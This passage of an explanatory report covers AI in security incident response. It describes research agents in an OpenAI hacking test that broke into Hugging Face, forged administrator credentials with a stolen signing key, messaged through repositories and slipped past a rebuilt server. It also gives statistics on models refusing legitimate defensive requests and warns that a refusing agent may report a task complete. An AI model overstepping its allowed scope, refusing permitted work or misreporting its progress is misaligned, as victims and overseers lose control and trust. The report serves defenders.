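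Outside evidence supports some of the results. Breached.Company reports that later accounts from OpenAI, the independent investigators and the maker of Artifactory agree with Hugging Face's on the forensic facts. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had replaced two exposed credentials before OpenAI asked it to. But this evidence concerns the findings of an investigation that staff and outside specialists also worked on, so it doesn't show how much the AI got right by itself. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also points out that finding no mass theft in the logs reviewed doesn't prove that nothing was stolen.

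### When a model refuses to help

Other defenders met refusals before Hugging Face did. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3, which users can run themselves.

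| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of others. Explaining that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests with such an explanation, but only 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed it. Attackers often pretend to have permission, so models may have learned to distrust the claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the underlying problem with an example in which two users ask for identical actions. It proposes weighing how much a request would help an attacker against how much it would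 help defenders.

The models in the competition date from 2024, so current rates will differ. The zero rate for log analysis is also a poor guide to an automated intrusion, whose logs may consist largely of attack commands. Hugging Face found this two years later with newer models.

When an AI model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do the work by hand. An AI agent that investigates alone may skip the refused step, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it might then report the task as complete. If an investigation takes 20 requests and each has an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 93%. Responders therefore need to see which steps an agent couldn't finish.

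SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing a hosted model on real attack data before an incident and keeping a local model ready. The manufacturer should also test the local model's accuracy. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a general model that ran locally had a recall of 81%, meaning it found 81% of what it should have, while a smaller model built for security found 71%. Both models are old by now, but the gap between them is a reason not to choose a model just because it is labelled as a security model.

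### Looking for a rare mistake

Suppose the manufacturer's AI dismisses 1,000 alerts in a day and is wrong about five. A person checking its work is looking for one mistake in every 200 alerts, much like a radar operator watching for a rare signal. People miss a larger share of signals when they are rare, so the AI's remaining mistakes become harder to catch as it gets more accurate. Fatigue could make this worse, especially if a tired responder has to keep up with the AI's decisions in real time.

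The AI's mistakes are also less obvious than a double jump on Mackworth's clock. A false statement can be as fluent as a true one, and an alert the AI wrongly dismissed usually looks harmless to the responder too.

A more accurate AI can still leave fewer errors overall, even if people catch a smaller share of them. But if the AI makes five mistakes in 1,000 alerts and a reviewer catches 40% of them, the reviewer reads all 1,000 to correct two. At one minute each, that takes almost 17 hours, which a short-handed team could probably use better. One executive interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said their worries "went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

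### Four ways to catch the AI's mistakes

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can reduce a person's over-reliance on it, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. It also preserves a second opinion that is independent of the AI's. In a medical study of more than 2,100 written cases, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different mistakes. That benefit shrinks if people adjust their answers toward the AI's before the answers are combined.

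Deciding before seeing the AI's answer means doing the work twice, so it suits a few important judgements. On Monday night, the day lead could take five minutes to write down how the intruder probably got in before reading the model's explanation, but nobody could do this for 1,000 alerts. Singh and colleagues also note that making people wait for an AI's answer can lead them to rely on it too little.

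Links to raw evidence make an AI's output easier to check. The best field evidence for them is the university analysts' response to screenshots, but it shows only that links increase use of an AI, not that they help analysts catch more of its errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. A screenshot of a log entry meets that condition better than a paragraph of reasoning does. As in a handoff summary, though, links can't show what the AI left out.

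A team can also plant mistakes, as Bono did, and count how many its analysts catch. This gives analysts feedback they seldom get from real attacks and makes mistakes less rare. Ten planted mistakes give only a rough estimate, because an analyst who catches eight might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Planted mistakes also take time and could lead someone to isolate a healthy machine, so a team should use them on ordinary days and remove them once an incident begins. Bono used them to measure behaviour and didn't test whether they make analysts more careful afterwards.

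Finally, someone can check a random sample of the alerts the AI dismissed. Checking 50 a day takes less than an hour at one minute per alert. If 1% of the dismissals are wrong, one day's sample has a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake, and five days of samples have a 92% chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether the filter works, but a slow way to catch a particular intruder.

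The same method works for a reconstructed timeline. If Hugging Face's staff had compared 300 randomly chosen events with the original log and found no errors, they could have been fairly confident that the AI had misread fewer than 1% of the 17,000 events. Up to 170 errors could still have remained, so they would also have wanted to check every event that involved an administrator's credentials.

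Few operations centres seem to use such safeguards yet. Most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted a human to verify AI output, and some reported doing so routinely. Nearly all of them mentioned having models retrieve the organisation's own records before answering, but only one had a system that did.

Even centres that check samples need a rule for handling the mistakes they find. If the manufacturer's analyst discovers that the filter wrongly dismissed a login from the backup account, the analyst should reopen every alert that the filter dismissed for the same reason, not just that one, because an intruder who got past the filter once has probably used the account again.

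## Automatic containment and human authority

Reopening alerts that a filter wrongly dismissed can show where an intruder has been, but someone still has to disable the backup account to stop the intruder. Software could do that within seconds if the manufacturer allowed it to act without human approval, but it could cut off a healthy machine just as quickly.

### What happens when nobody answers

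Suppose the manufacturer's security software detects the odd login at 2:10 on Saturday morning. If the company requires human approval, the software proposes disabling the account and waits until someone agrees. If people have only a veto, the software alerts them and disables the account after, say, five minutes unless someone objects. Under pre-authorised containment, the software or a junior analyst disables the account immediately, following rules the company agreed beforehand, and someone reviews the action later.

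The choice between requiring human approval and giving people a veto matters most when nobody answers the phone. The intruder carries on if the software needs approval, but if people only have a veto, the software disables the account after five minutes. An unanswered veto therefore has the same effect as pre-authorised containment, apart from the delay.

Containment actions need different levels of authority because some are more disruptive and harder to reverse than others. Isolating one laptop stops one person's work, and someone can usually reconnect it in minutes. Revoking a credential also stops any program that relies on it. Cutting off a network segment isolates every machine in it, including healthy ones. Shutting down a service affects everyone who uses it and may take hours to reverse.

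Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a US aviation report on several airlines that ranked their cockpit automation on a single scale of levels. With experience, the airlines found that the features didn't fit such a scale and let pilots combine them as the situation required. The manufacturer could likewise set authority separately for each containment action.

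### The cost of waiting

The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 320 actions an hour on 11 July, according to the daily count noze reports. The table shows how many actions an intruder could take at that pace while defenders wait, and the chance that at least one action gets the intruder further into the network. Nobody has published the real success rate, so the last two columns use invented rates.

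| Delay | Actions | If 1 in 100 succeeds | If 1 in 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute veto period | 27 | 24% | 3% |
| 15-minute approval | 80 | 55% | 8% |
| One hour | 320 | 96% | 27% |
| Eight-hour night | 2,560 | Almost 100% | 92% |

The number of actions measures the intruder's opportunities, not the damage, and most of the agents' actions in July failed. The percentages also hold only if each attempt is independent, but agents that repeat the same useless method 80 times gain very little.

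At Hugging Face, a 15-minute wait for approval might have made little difference. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on a server to administrator access on several clusters, and 15 minutes is about 2% of that time. The greater problem was that no urgent warning reached the people who could have approved containment. In a faster intrusion, where the intruder needs only 72 minutes to steal data, a 15-minute wait would use up about a fifth of the time available to stop the theft.

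Approval at night may also be a poor safeguard. Someone woken at 2:30 to approve an action within 15 minutes has to decide while still groggy, and may accept the software's proposal without much checking.

### Containment that failed or went too far

Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing automatic containment with human approval during real intrusions. The best evidence comes from individual cases, and several show that fast containment isn't always enough. In the CISA exercise, one team isolated machines within 2 to 20 minutes and still lost control of its Windows domain.

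OpenAI had to widen its containment step by step. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders stopped six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running and initially cut off all outbound network access for workloads in the affected research environment.

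Removing accounts would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents had found a stolen signing key in a cache and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials. Responders facing such an intruder also have to replace the key, which normally invalidates legitimate users' credentials too. Software authorized to revoke one account shouldn't automatically be authorized to replace a signing key.

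Shutting down a service may also stop an intrusion only temporarily. OpenAI's rebuilt package server rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but agents soon got through it again using a different flaw.

Defenders' own software has caused large outages. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program wrongly identified a core Windows file as a virus and quarantined it, which made many Windows XP computers restart repeatedly. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The cause was a programming error, not a mistaken containment decision, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand. Isolating a laptop is easy to reverse only if the machine still works and someone can reach it, and reversing the same mistake on 10,000 laptops is much harder.

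The manufacturer could limit the damage by letting software isolate no more than five machines an hour without a person's approval. This would also make it harder for an attacker to shut the company down by making healthy machines look infected. A fast-spreading intruder could also compromise more than five machines in an hour, so the software should page someone when it reaches the limit.

### Taking over when the software fails

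Automatic containment can also stop working, and then a person has to take over. That person needs situation awareness: knowing what state the system is in and what is likely to happen next. People may lose that awareness when software has been making the decisions. A responder who wakes to find that software has isolated 12 machines overnight may not know which others the intruder has reached, or why the software left them connected.

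In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments on a trade-off in automation. More automation improves performance while it works but makes the consequences worse when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, then correlated these ranks with people's results. Correlations can range from −1 to 1. More automation correlated with better routine performance (0.51), but also with worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34) and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29).

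The trade-off was strongest in experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose or carried out an action. There, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, though this figure appears to come from only two experiments. Moving from alerts to automatic containment is the same kind of change, because the software then acts as well as analyses.

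Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four showed little sign of it. They then tested for it with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, and found that the operators' situation awareness improved when software handled more of a test procedure (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*).

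Wickens and colleagues reply that the software in the simulator never failed. The faults were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, and software that helps people manage such faults might well improve their performance. They also argue that the researchers measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the current values. The operators reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

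The nuclear study is therefore encouraging about trained people working with reliable software, but it doesn't show how they would cope if the software isolated the wrong machines or stopped isolating any. Responders can prepare by practising containment by hand, and the software can record each action and its reason in the team's live log. Both precautions are sensible, but the experiments didn't test them on responders.

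### Official advice and company reforms

US agencies have recommended agreeing on containment in advance. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers toolkits that use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these toolkits at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations.

The alert advises organisations to name authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". It also recommends rehearsing response plans, restricting what each account can do, dividing networks into segments, and watching for bursts of activity or disabled security tools. Segmentation helps containment because a company can cut off one part of its network without stopping the rest.

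*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes CISA's alert as a call for speed and advance authorisation, though CISA sets no time limit. The alert's recommendation on containment is about authorising people. CISA doesn't specify when software should act alone, and it offers no test results showing that following its advice reduces losses.

Other recent advice is similar. According to an executive quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), an FBI programme called Countershift emphasises deciding in advance who has authority to act. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices in October.

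In *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, Kramarz (2026), who writes for Cisco's threat research group, also recommends naming decision-makers and rehearsing. Kramarz expects AI attackers to become quieter once people train or instruct them to stay hidden. If so, software that acts only on bursts of activity will miss more of them.

Hugging Face and OpenAI have both reported making changes. Hugging Face now pages responders faster, which shortens the wait for a human but doesn't contain an intrusion by itself. It also tightened its admission controls, the automatic rules that decide which new workloads may run on its clusters. These rules can stop some dangerous actions without waking anyone, but rules that are too strict can block legitimate work. Hugging Face's disclosure, published within days of the attack, includes no figures on false pages or response times.

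OpenAI now uses software to check its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If this rule had covered the 27 June alert, staff could have let the hacking test continue only by showing that the alert was false. Even under this rule, agents working at the 11 July pace could take another 320 actions if notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes.

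When OpenAI published its report, it was building a system to end evaluations automatically if paged staff didn't respond within a short time, which would in effect give staff a veto. It also planned to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. Specifying who may approve restoration matters because someone must be able to reverse a mistaken containment, even at night.

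OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own assessment, made in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false pages the same system would have sent in the preceding weeks.

OpenAI also controls the agents, which is an advantage most defenders lack. It can pause them and lose some research time, whereas a victim has to disconnect its own machines.

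### Where a wrong shutdown can injure someone

Hospitals and industrial plants may need fast containment most, but they have the most to lose from a mistake. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told Zurier that whoever gets a 2 a.m. alert at a small water utility may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens said that a rural hospital may have only a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight.

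Waiting for a person to respond can also injure people, which is an argument for software that acts on its own. An intruder left alone until morning could lock patient records or interfere with water treatment. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security told Zurier that organisations can't match autonomous attacks just by hiring more people, and he wants the government to set standards for automated containment.

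Thomas and Eichenbaum want public funding for shared round-the-clock monitoring and regional responders. Thomas says the responders should understand industrial systems, because a security analyst may not know how disconnecting a controller will affect a pump. All three work for companies that sell security products, and they offered opinions rather than results.

The two approaches can be combined. Software at the water utility could isolate office computers immediately, while an engineer who knows the plant decides whether to disconnect the pump controls. During planned maintenance, staff could find out which links the plant can do without. If the pumps run safely with the office network disconnected, the utility could let software cut that link at night as well.

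### When to act first

A defender can compare the harm of waiting with the harm of acting by mistake. Let p be the probability that the intrusion is real, D the extra harm if it is real and defenders wait for approval, and W the harm if it isn't and they act anyway. Acting first is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + D)

An action that someone can quickly reverse has a small W, so software needs less confidence to take it. The formula assumes that the person asked for approval always decides correctly, so the case for letting software act before asking is stronger when that person is tired and will sometimes be wrong.

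If the software wrongly disabled the manufacturer's backup account, staff would spend about two hours rerunning the nightly backup. Suppose that, during a real intrusion, waiting 15 minutes gives the intruder a 10% chance of reaching another server, which would take 100 hours to clean up. Waiting would then add ten hours of cleanup on average, so the software should act if the chance of a real intrusion is above 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%. The company would have to check past alerts to see whether the software's confidence scores match how often it is right.

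The same reasoning suggests different authority for each action at night:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating an office laptop | One person can't work until someone reconnects it | Software acts at once, up to five machines an hour |
| Disabling the backup account | A missed backup | Software acts at once, except on the scheduling server |
| Cutting off the design department's segment | Dozens of people can't work if it lasts until morning | Software acts after five minutes unless the analyst objects |
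| Shutting down the scheduling server | Production stops | The operations director approves |

The second case is a hospital whose software detects suspicious traffic in the network segment that links bedside monitors to the nurses' station. Cutting the segment could prevent nurses from hearing an alarm, and leaving it connected could let an intruder disable the monitors. Suppose the hospital's doctors and engineers judge that a mistaken cut would do nine times as much harm as a 15-minute delay during a real attack. The probability of a real attack would then need to be above 90% before the software cut the segment, and few alerts would justify that much confidence.

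A person should approve disconnecting a hospital network segment that contains patient monitors, after checking that nurses are ready to watch patients at the bedside. Until then, software could block the segment's internet connection, provided the hospital has tested that the monitors work without it.

If nobody can answer for eight hours, the delay is 32 times as long. If the harm grows in proportion, the required confidence falls from 90% to 9 / 41, or about 22%. The formula would then support cutting off the monitors even when the alert is probably false. A hospital in that position would do better to pay for someone to answer the phone at night, even if it has to share that person with other hospitals.
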